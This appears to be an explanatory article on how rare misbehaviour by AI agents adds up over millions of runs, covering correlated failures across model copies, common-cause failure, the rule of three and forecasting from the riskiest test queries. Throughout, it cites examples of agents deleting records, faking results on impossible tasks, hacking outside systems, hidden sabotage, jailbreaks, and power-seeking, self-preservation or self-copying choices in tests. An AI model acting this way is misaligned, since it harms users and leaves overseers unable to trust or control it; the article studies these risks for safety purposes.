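# Rare misbehaviour in AI agents deployed in great numbers

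## What is the worry about rare misbehaviour in AI agents that run in great numbers?

An AI agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks as well as describe them. Shivam's *AI in 2026* gives the example of booking a flight. A chatbot can explain how to do it, while an agent can search the flights, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once the customer approves. Developers typically test models on some thousands of examples before release, but customers then use them many millions of times. The worry is that misbehaviour too rare to appear in the tests could still occur in use.

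Suppose an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as wiping a customer's records after a job fails, once in a million runs. If its developer tests it on ten thousand tasks, the chance of seeing the fault even once is about 1 per cent, so the results will almost certainly look the same as a harmless agent's. If customers then run the agent a hundred million times, the expected number of wiped databases is about a hundred, and the chance of none is practically zero. The developer was not careless and the agent did not change after release, but ten thousand tests were too few to reveal such a rare fault.

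In practice, the gap between testing and use is at least this large. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions of queries a day for models in use. A query is a single question to a model and involves less work than an agent's run, so the comparison with agents is loose. The paper also separates the problem of scale from the more familiar complaint that test questions differ from real ones. Even a test set drawn from exactly the questions that users will ask can miss a failure, because it contains far fewer questions.

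### Weights, instances and runs

A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input text into probabilities for what comes next. Every copy of the model has the same weights. An instance is one running copy, with its own context and tools. The context is the text the instance works from at a given moment, including the operator's instructions, the user's request and the record of what has happened so far. Tools are the programs the instance can call.

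How much harm a bad run can do depends on the agent's tools. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots, which can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (RTTNews, 2026) reports that a Dot has its own virtual computer, connects to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services, and can sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords.

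Many quite different agents can share the same weights. At the security company Abnormal AI, whose agents investigate emails, teams build a new agent by picking capabilities from a shared catalogue and adding a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. The company's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* counts it as an advantage that an improvement to one capability reaches every agent that uses it. A defect in a capability would presumably spread the same way, and a defect in the weights would reach every agent built on them.

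A run is one instance's work on one task from start to finish. The per-run rate is the probability that a run, drawn from a stated mix of tasks, contains the misbehaviour in question. Where a run ends is partly a convention. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its user has just bought, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This is easy to count as one run. The same page also describes an agent that watches for apartments, which could go on for weeks and be counted as one run or fifty. Two published rates are comparable only if both use the same convention.

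### Why the same model does different things

Two runs on the same input can produce different results. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). The surrounding program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the context before the model computes again. A continuation with a probability of one in a thousand will come up about once in a thousand draws. In an agent, some of the tokens are commands to tools, and the tools' output also goes into the context, so one unlikely draw near the start can change the rest of the run.

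An operator can remove most of this randomness by having the model always choose the most likely next token. The agent then does nearly the same thing each time it gets the same input. Rare misbehaviour can still occur because inputs differ from run to run, and the most likely continuation may be a bad one for some of them.

Jones and colleagues make the idea precise with the elicitation probability, which is the share of outputs that contain a given behaviour when a model is sampled repeatedly on the same input. They found many queries for which this share is above zero but below one in a hundred. Some of these were jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety training. The model refused in most samples but occasionally gave usable instructions.

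A disposition in a system of this kind can be defined as the probability that it acts in a certain way in a given situation. The word doesn't imply that the system has wishes or plans. The probability means little unless the situation is specified. The per-run rate is the average of these probabilities over the situations that the system encounters.

The per-run rate is an average over all tasks, so it doesn't show where the misbehaviour occurs. One model might misbehave with a probability of one in a million on every task. Another might behave perfectly except on tasks that cannot be done as specified, which make up one in 100,000 of its tasks and on which it fakes the result one time in ten. Both have a per-run rate of one in a million, and ten thousand ordinary tests would most likely show nothing wrong with either. But a tester who tried ten impossible tasks on the second model would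 have about a 65 per cent chance of catching it, and a customer whose work consisted of impossible tasks would meet the fault in about one run in ten. Choosing particular tasks would not make the first model's misbehaviour any easier to find. The conditional rate is the probability of misbehaviour in a particular circumstance. Whether real failures are concentrated in a few circumstances or spread evenly over all of them affects nearly everything that one can do about them.

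### The argument in four claims

People tend to state the worry in one breath. It has four parts:

1. Misbehaviour that is rare per run becomes likely to happen somewhere once there are enough runs.
2. One such event can matter greatly.
3. One deviant agent can influence others, so that what starts in one run need not stay there.
4. Evidence about typical behaviour, whether it comes from tests or from study of the weights, is therefore not enough to show that a deployment is safe.

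Each of these claims could be false independently of the others, and the worry does not require all of them. If rare failures happen but each does little harm and does not spread to other agents, the result is a trickle of complaints. The problem would become serious if a single failure did great harm or if failures spread to other agents.

The arithmetic behind the claim about many runs is hard to dispute if the rate of misbehaviour is above zero and constant, but that rate may not be one in a million. At one in a quadrillion (a million billion), a hundred million runs would carry a one-in-ten-million chance of a single incident, which is too small to worry about. Some failures may need circumstances that never occur in practice. A developer may also notice the first incident and correct every copy at once, so that later runs no longer have the old rate. The best evidence that small non-zero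 probabilities are common comes from queries designed to break the model. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary of the paper by Jones and colleagues, gives the example of a jailbreak that looks useless after thousands of attempts but works after a million. This is a fair picture of determined attackers, but weaker evidence about an agent that is doing someone's bookkeeping with nobody trying to mislead it.

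Both the paper and Anthropic's summary give the possibility that a single failure could be catastrophic as a reason for wanting the measurements, without much argument. Whether a failure could be catastrophic depends on what the agent can reach. If a shopping agent buys the wrong thing, its user loses the price of the item, and refunds can cover a hundred such purchases in a hundred million runs, so the average matters most. A single failure could do far more harm if the agent has free access to a company's servers. Much of what researchers have measured is also mild. To forecast power-seeking, for instance, they gave the model multiple-choice questions, and one answer they counted as bad was preferring to "create new policies" over analysing the existing ones. The frequency of such answers does not show how often a model would act dangerously.

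One agent can influence others only through a shared channel, meaning anything that carries one agent's output to another, such as messages, files or a common memory. Recruitment here means that an agent causes others to join its misbehaviour through such a channel. Companies do treat the possibility as real. Anthropic has a monitoring system meant to catch, among other things, behaviour that develops gradually across several agents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the outside systems of the startup Hugging Face. Still, agents that work in isolation cannot recruit others, and agents that receive a deviant's message may ignore or report it. Because the agents all have the same weights, a message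 that sways one copy may well sway many, but most copies are in ordinary situations and share the ordinary disposition to refuse.

The claim about evidence differs from the others because it concerns what anyone can know. A good average does not prove an agent safe, but this does not imply that the agent is dangerous. Someone could accept that rare events happen, do harm and spread, and still reject the claim because they think evidence from ordinary runs can be used to predict the extraordinary ones. Jones and colleagues try to do this by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a small test set to the riskiest in a much larger deployment. It might also be possible to learn from a model's weights what it would do on inputs that nobody has tried. A good average is still valuable, even though it is not enough. If better training lowers the rate in the opening example from one in a million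 to one in a billion, the expected number of incidents in a hundred million runs falls from 100 to 0.1.

### How many runs there are

Whether a hundred million runs is a realistic number depends on the agent. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out to show the public, among other things, how well the company oversees the agents it uses internally. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August, and that together they made more than a billion decisions that month. Mint adds that the count covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

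The number of runs a day depends on how many agents are working at once and how long each run takes. If a run takes an hour, 30,000 agents working at once make 720,000 runs a day, and a one-in-a-million fault would appear every day or two. If a run takes a whole day, the fault would appear about once a month. Anthropic also screens every action before it happens, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. This figure is not a rate of misbehaviour, because the monitor checks single steps and may block harmless ones or miss bad ones.

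OpenAI's numbers are larger but harder to convert into agent runs. RTTNews reports that, as of December 2026, 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and more than 100 million subscribers pay for it. Much of that use is presumably conversation. But in the same month OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay 20 dollars a month, when individuals had previously needed a 100-dollar plan to use it. If one paying subscriber in a hundred gave an agent one task a day, that alone would produce about a million runs a day, and a hundred million in a little over three months.

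Abnormal AI reports that its email agents completed an average of about 77,800 investigations a day between 29 September and 28 October 2026, or about 2.3 million in total. A fault that occurs once in a million investigations would have happened about twice in that period at this one firm, though the damage might have been no more than a misjudged email.

The number of AI agents will probably grow. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by the institute Epoch AI, estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. This is an estimate of capacity, based on projected shipments of memory chips. Slow construction of data centres could delay that capacity, and there may not be enough work for so many agents.

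### Why people disagree

Some think AI is far easier to shape than a human being, because developers can train a model and have white-box access to it, meaning they can read and change its weights and internal activity rather than only see its outputs. Others agree that this is true of average behaviour but doubt that it holds in the tail, the rare extreme that contains the worst inputs and outputs and gives training few examples to work on.

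## How does a tiny chance per run add up over many runs of the same model?

Suppose that each run of an agent misbehaves with probability p, and that what happens in one run has no bearing on any other. One run is then clean with probability 1 − p. Two runs are both clean with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them misbehaves is therefore

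1 − (1 − p)^n.

For small p, 1 − p is almost equal to e^(−p), where e is the constant 2.718…, so the chance of at least one incident is very nearly 1 − e^(−np). This form is easier to use because it depends only on np, the expected number of incidents. When np is 0.01, the chance of any incident is about 1 per cent. When np is 1 it is 63 per cent, and when np is 3 it is 95 per cent. When np is 10, the chance of no incident is about one in 22,000.

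The table gives the chance of at least one incident, followed by the expected number.

| Per-run rate | 10,000 runs | 1 million runs | 100 million runs | 1 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63%; 1 | over 99.99%; 100 | over 99.99%; 10,000 | over 99.99%; 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1%; 0.01 | 63%; 1 | over 99.99%; 100 | over 99.99%; 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01%; 0.0001 | 1%; 0.01 | 63%; 1 | over 99.99%; 10 |
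| 1 in a billion | 0.001%; 0.00001 | 0.1%; 0.001 | 9.5%; 0.1 | 63%; 1 |

If a model misbehaves at a rate of one in a million, then over a million runs there is a 37 per cent chance of no incidents, a 37 per cent chance of exactly one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. People sometimes mistakenly take such a rate to mean that one incident is certain.

Real runs do not all carry the same risk, but this alone changes the calculation little. To find the chance that at least one query elicits the misbehaviour, Jones and colleagues multiply together each query's chance of not eliciting it and subtract the product from one. When the individual probabilities of eliciting it are small, their sum replaces np. The method works for any mixture of safe and risky runs, as long as the runs are independent.

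### What the copies have in common

The random part of each answer is nearly independent across copies of one model, but the copies are closely tied in another sense. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured both in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They had 15 small to medium-sized models estimate quantities that nobody can simply look up, and collected 2.5 million answers before any of the copies could communicate. For a given model and question, the correlation between the random parts of two answers lay between −0.010 and 0.032, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving in perfect step.

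Across questions, however, the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, because both answers contained the model's typical mistake on each question. If the errors of N answers have a correlation of ρ, the answers are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty answers at 0.906 are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, and averaging thirty reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7 per cent.

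These were errors of estimation, not misbehaviour, but runs of an AI model have a similar structure, since each makes its own random draws from probabilities that all the copies share. Copies at one company also tend to share a system prompt and a set of tools, and an update can change all of them in an afternoon. An outsider's estimate of one in a million per run may therefore average two different possibilities, that the model's rate is much higher or that it is zero.

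### A flaw in every copy or in none

Suppose a model version has a 1 per cent chance of containing a certain flaw. If the flaw is present, every copy misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, and if it is absent, no copy does. The average rate is 1 per cent of one in 10,000, which is one in a million. The next table compares this model with one whose runs each carry an independent one-in-a-million risk.

| Runs | Expected incidents, either model | Chance of any, independent risk | Chance of any, shared flaw | Expected incidents if the flaw is present |
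|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% | 100 |
| 100 million | 100 | over 99.99% | 1% | 10,000 |

Over a million runs, the independent risk has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one incident. With the shared flaw, the chance is only about 1 per cent, but when incidents do occur, there are about a hundred. More runs cannot raise that 1 per cent, because in the other 99 per cent of cases the flaw is absent.

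The general rule behind this is Jensen's inequality. It concerns curves that bend upwards, like a hanging chain, and states that the average of the curve's values is at least as high as the curve's value at the average point. The chance that n runs all stay clean, (1 − p)^n, is such a curve when one plots it against p: it drops steeply at first and then levels out. If P is the uncertain rate that all the copies share, and E[ ] means the average over that uncertainty, then

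E[(1 − P)^n] ≥ (1 − E[P])^n.

The left side is the true chance of no incidents, and the right side is the chance given by putting the average rate into the formula for independent runs. In the example with a million runs, these are 99 per cent and 37 per cent respectively. Uncertainty about a shared rate therefore either makes at least one incident less likely than the formula suggests or leaves the chance unchanged.

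The expected number of incidents is n times the average rate in both cases. With a shared flaw, fewer deployments have any incidents, so those that do must have more of them on average. Among million-run deployments with at least one incident, the average is 1.6 incidents with independent risk and a hundred with the shared flaw. The variance of the count, a measure of spread, rises from 1 to 100.

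Whether this is good news depends on the kind of harm. If each incident does the same amount of harm and the harm adds up, the two models are equally bad on average. If one incident would be a disaster and further ones could add little, the shared flaw is a much smaller risk. The shared flaw is the greater risk if harm requires several runs to deviate together.

A series of incidents is also easier to notice than a single one. With the flaw present, the first incident would come after about 10,000 runs on average. A developer who recognised it and corrected every copy at once would prevent nearly all of the other 99. This would reduce the damage but not the 1 per cent chance that something goes wrong.

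The ceiling of 1 per cent applies to one version of one model. If developers released a hundred versions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, the chance that at least one version had it would be 63 per cent. But successive versions usually share much of their training, so their chances of having the flaw are unlikely to be independent.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers faced the same problem long before language models existed. They call it a common-cause failure when several units fail together because they share a flaw or a trigger, and they usually study it in backup systems. Suppose a plant has three pumps, any one of which is enough, and each fails on one start in a thousand. If the pumps fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion starts. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables all the pumps, such as a bad batch of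 lubricant, they fail together about once in 10,000 starts. This calculation uses the beta-factor model, which assumes that a common cause makes every unit in the group fail. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software maker's manual, describes it as the most basic model of its kind.

A common cause of failure makes it more likely that all the units fail and less likely that at least one does. Both effects matter to operators of AI agents, because it is tempting to have a second copy of a model check the first one's work, and the second copy may have the same flaw.

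Copies of a model that share a flaw that causes a failure once in 10,000 runs will fail at scattered times. A shared trigger, such as a faulty update or a web page that thousands of agents read on the same morning, could make them fail within the same hour.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, all the versions run on every input and a majority vote decides the output. If three programs each failed independently on one input in a thousand, two or more would fail together on only about three inputs in a million. The best-known test of this hope is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

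Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Finally, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program.

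Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. If the programs failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on the same input about 127 times, according to a calculation from their individual failure rates in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, roughly a hundred standard deviations more than independent failures would produce on average. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

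Programmers who never spoke to each other made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different result at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. They also considered whether testing might remove individual slips and leave the common misconceptions.

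Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* defended it. The original claim was limited to a single application with student programmers, and it allowed that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Anyone who assumes that agents fail independently once in a billion runs faces the same difficulty.

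### Do different models fail separately?

Copies of one model share far more than those 27 students did. Companies also use models from different developers, but these can share flaws too. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages and obtained 48 programs that passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on the million inputs. The other 21 often failed on the same inputs. Two or more programs were wrong on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. When asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

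Voting still helped a good deal. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst trio failed on 419. Dependence reduced the benefit of having several versions but did not cancel it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues with a similar result. Combining models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict.

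The broadest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, where 71 models answered about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Even people who had never met would agree more than 33 per cent of the time if one wrong option looked tempting, but tempting options cannot explain why some pairs of models agreed more than others. Models from the same company tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, so a customer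 who bought both for safety would have gained almost nothing on those questions. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. Correlated errors make majority votes less accurate. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

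Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and every model was wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2 per cent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. An error in an answer key would also make every model look wrong at once. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for this in their own data, where the errors of two different models correlated at 0.591, and found that suspect answers accounted for only a small part of the effect.

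All of this concerns wrong answers and faulty code. Models that share a misconception about geometry do not necessarily share a tendency to delete a customer's records or evade a restriction, which are different kinds of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents on the same base model may fail together, but adds that evidence of this from deployed systems is still limited. It seems reasonable to treat different models as partly independent, and copies of one model as sharing its flaws.

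### Longer runs and changing rates

So far each run has counted as one chance to fail, but a run may contain five actions or five thousand. If each action has a probability q of misbehaviour, a run of k actions goes wrong with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is close to kq when kq is small. If q is one in ten million, about one in a million ten-action runs goes wrong, compared with about one in 10,000 thousand-action runs. An operator who gives its agents longer tasks can therefore raise the number of incidents a hundredfold without adding any runs. Anthropic's internal agents make more than a billion decisions a month, so even one bad action in a billion would mean about one incident a month.

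Actions within a run are less independent than separate runs, because each action depends on a context that includes all the earlier ones. An agent that has failed twice to open a file in the permitted way may be more likely to try a forbidden way next. It may also notice an early slip and undo it. The probability of misbehaviour per action can rise or fall during a run, so multiplying it by the number of actions gives only a first estimate.

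OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where exposure of this kind seems to have mattered. The company reports that a model trained for long tasks had more opportunities for unwanted actions because it was so persistent. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It later restored limited access with new tests and monitoring of whole runs. The length of the runs may not have been the only cause, since the model was also new and worked on open-ended problems.

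The rate of misbehaviour also depends on the kind of work the agent does. Suppose an agent does 99 million ordinary runs with a risk of one in a billion each, and one million difficult runs with a risk of one in a million each. The ordinary runs contribute about 0.1 expected incidents and the difficult ones contribute 1, which gives a 67 per cent chance of at least one incident. If difficult work grows from 1 per cent of the total to 10 per cent, the expected number rises to about 10 and an incident becomes almost certain, even though the model hasn't changed.

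Shifts of that size are realistic. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models and found that agents wrote where they should not have in 0.5 per cent of runs on average. When the researchers added a boundary that an agent could overstep, the share was 24.5 per cent. Small differences in wording may matter too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, found that estimates of harmful output could reveal how sensitive a model is to changes in its input. A trial with real users gives a developer a more realistic mix of tasks, but as Jones and colleagues note, it cannot capture later changes. Users find new purposes for an agent, and anyone who discovers an input that makes it misbehave can share it. A new version of the model may also fix one flaw and introduce another.

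### When is an incident nearly certain?

Writers often make the argument from scale without stating conditions. Angell and colleagues write that when people query models billions of times a day, "even rare worst-case behaviors will occur". How confident one should be that a given behaviour will occur depends on what one believes about its rate. A 95 per cent chance of at least one incident requires an expected number of about 3, which over a billion runs means a rate of about three in a billion. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the rate is at least that high should put the chance of an incident at 86 per cent or more. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rate is zero cannot put it above 50 per cent, however many runs there are.

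The conclusion is therefore strongest for failures that developers have already seen in several versions of a model, on tasks that customers will keep giving it. The rate of such a failure is clearly above zero, so enough further runs will produce it again unless someone corrects the cause. The conclusion is much weaker for a particular flaw that nobody has observed, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage one kind of work. However many times the model runs, the chance of an incident can't exceed the chance that the flaw exists, because a model without the flaw will never cause that incident.

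The chance of an incident also depends on how broadly one defines it. Suppose a model might have any of 200 different serious flaws, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being present. Any particular flaw is probably absent, but the chance that the model has at least one is about 87 per cent. Someone can therefore be fairly confident that a very large deployment will produce some serious failure and still have little idea which one.

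## Can testing reveal how often a very rare failure will occur?

A clean test result puts an upper limit on a failure rate. Suppose an agent misbehaves in none of m test runs. If its failure rate per run is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^m, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After m clean runs, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

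Ten thousand clean runs therefore leave open any rate up to 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million runs. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean runs, and lowering it to one in a billion takes three billion. Measuring a rate takes even more runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that ordinary sampling would need about a hundred billion outputs to estimate a one-in-a-billion probability with a standard error of 10 per cent, and only about a hundred of those outputs would contain the event.

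The rule also holds only if the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/m. A grader that wrongly flags one clean run in 10,000 will raise about a hundred false alarms for every real failure if the true failure rate is one in a million.

Engineers met this limit decades ago in life-critical software, such as an airliner's flight controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish such rates. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Driving in the United States results in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without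 a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that, for someone with no other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running equally long again without failing. A similar result holds for agents. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the test, then after m runs without failure, the chance that the next n runs are also free of failure is (m + 1)/(m + n + 1). After 10,000 such runs, this chance is about one in two for the next 10,000 and about one in 10,000 for the next hundred million.

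That starting assumption is pessimistic because it gives no weight to the possibility that the rate is exactly zero. In the earlier example, by contrast, a shared flaw has a 1 per cent chance of being present and, if present, causes one failure in 10,000 runs. After 30,000 clean runs, the chance that the flaw is present drops to about 0.05 per cent. A clean record is much more reassuring to someone who already had good reason to think the model sound, but that reason must come from evidence other than the test.

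### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

The rule of three treats every run as a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues get more information out of each test input by estimating its elicitation probability. A prompt that draws a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and one that does so once in a billion will usually both pass a single test, but the first is much closer to causing trouble. Their method, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, has four steps:

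1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1 per cent and 0.4 when p is 50 per cent.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test set of 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 1/1,000 of queries, the next one the top 2/1,000, and so on. Plot the logarithm of each fraction S against its score and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
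4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. The forecast score is −(log n + b)/a, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

Suppose, for example, that the fitted line passes through a score of −3.0 at one query in 100 and −2.5 at one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the riskiest query's score by 0.5.

| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest query | Its elicitation probability |
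|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.0 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 10,000 | −2.0 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 million | −1.0 | 6.6% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure. Yet the line predicts that a deployment of a million queries will include one that fails about once in fifteen attempts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the fraction above a given score falls in a nearly straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting this pattern in language models, but the main test is whether the forecasts come true.

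They forecast three different quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50 per cent.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the n queries once. It uses the at-least-one formula for runs with unequal risks.

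Different measures of risk can vary widely for the same set of queries. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is one in a million and no query crosses the 50 per cent threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63 per cent. An attacker looking for a prompt that works reliably cares about worst-query risk, while aggregate risk matters more to a company that runs many agents on ordinary work.

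For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers forecast how likely models were to give harmful information in reply, using small samples of the queries as test sets and larger samples as simulated deployments. For comparison, they also used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

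| Forecast | Test queries | Deployment queries | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful information | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful information | 100 to 1,000 | – | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, harmful information | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, multiple choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
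| Behaviour frequency, multiple choice | – | – | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, which is large for anyone deciding whether to release a model. But the probabilities ranged over dozens of powers of ten, and 72 per cent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. The log-normal method underestimated the worst query 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel-tail method. Both methods used the same test sets, but the log-normal method gave weight to typical queries, which in these experiments were a poorer guide to the extremes than the ten riskiest queries.

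The multiple-choice tests had less to do with attackers. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that set the model up as an assistant in various fields, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which showed power-seeking, self-preservation or an attempt to copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were less accurate in the case that mattered most, when no system prompt in the test set made the bad answer more likely than the other. The worst-query error then rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal method.

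Most of the misuse forecasts estimated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which researchers can compute directly from the model without sampling. In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and searched them for a keyword. They correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. But 500 samples cannot distinguish a probability of one in 100,000 from zero, so this sampling method works only if the model already fails fairly often on some test queries.

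The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than their test sets, whereas going from 1,000 tests to a billion runs is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would take billions of queries.

### When the test set misses a kind of failure

A forecast made by extending a straight line through the ten highest scores can only reflect the kinds of input in the test set. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses mathematically how such forecasts go wrong. With ten points, the method tends to err on the safe side, predicting too much risk for almost any realistic ratio of deployment size to test size, even when the true tail is a straight line. If the true tail bends, the forecast is too high when extreme scores are rarer than the line implies and too low when they are more common.

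The danger is that a deployment will include a rare group of high-risk inputs that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately created this situation with a program that had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. About 1.5 layouts in 1,000 were full of traps. On average, a test set contained 0.15 of these layouts and a deployment about three. About 86 per cent of test sets would therefore contain none, while 95 per cent of deployments would include at least one. A forecast based only on layouts without traps would be much too low.

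Agents could easily face the same problem. The model in an earlier example fakes results only on impossible tasks, which make up one in 100,000 of its tasks. A test set of 1,000 tasks has a 1 per cent chance of including an impossible one, while a deployment of a million runs will include about ten.

To remedy this, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that its failures are easier to predict. During extra training, they repeatedly split a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger deployment set, forecast failures in the deployment set from results on the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could become more predictable by getting worse, so they block any adjustment that would raise the risk of failure on a task.

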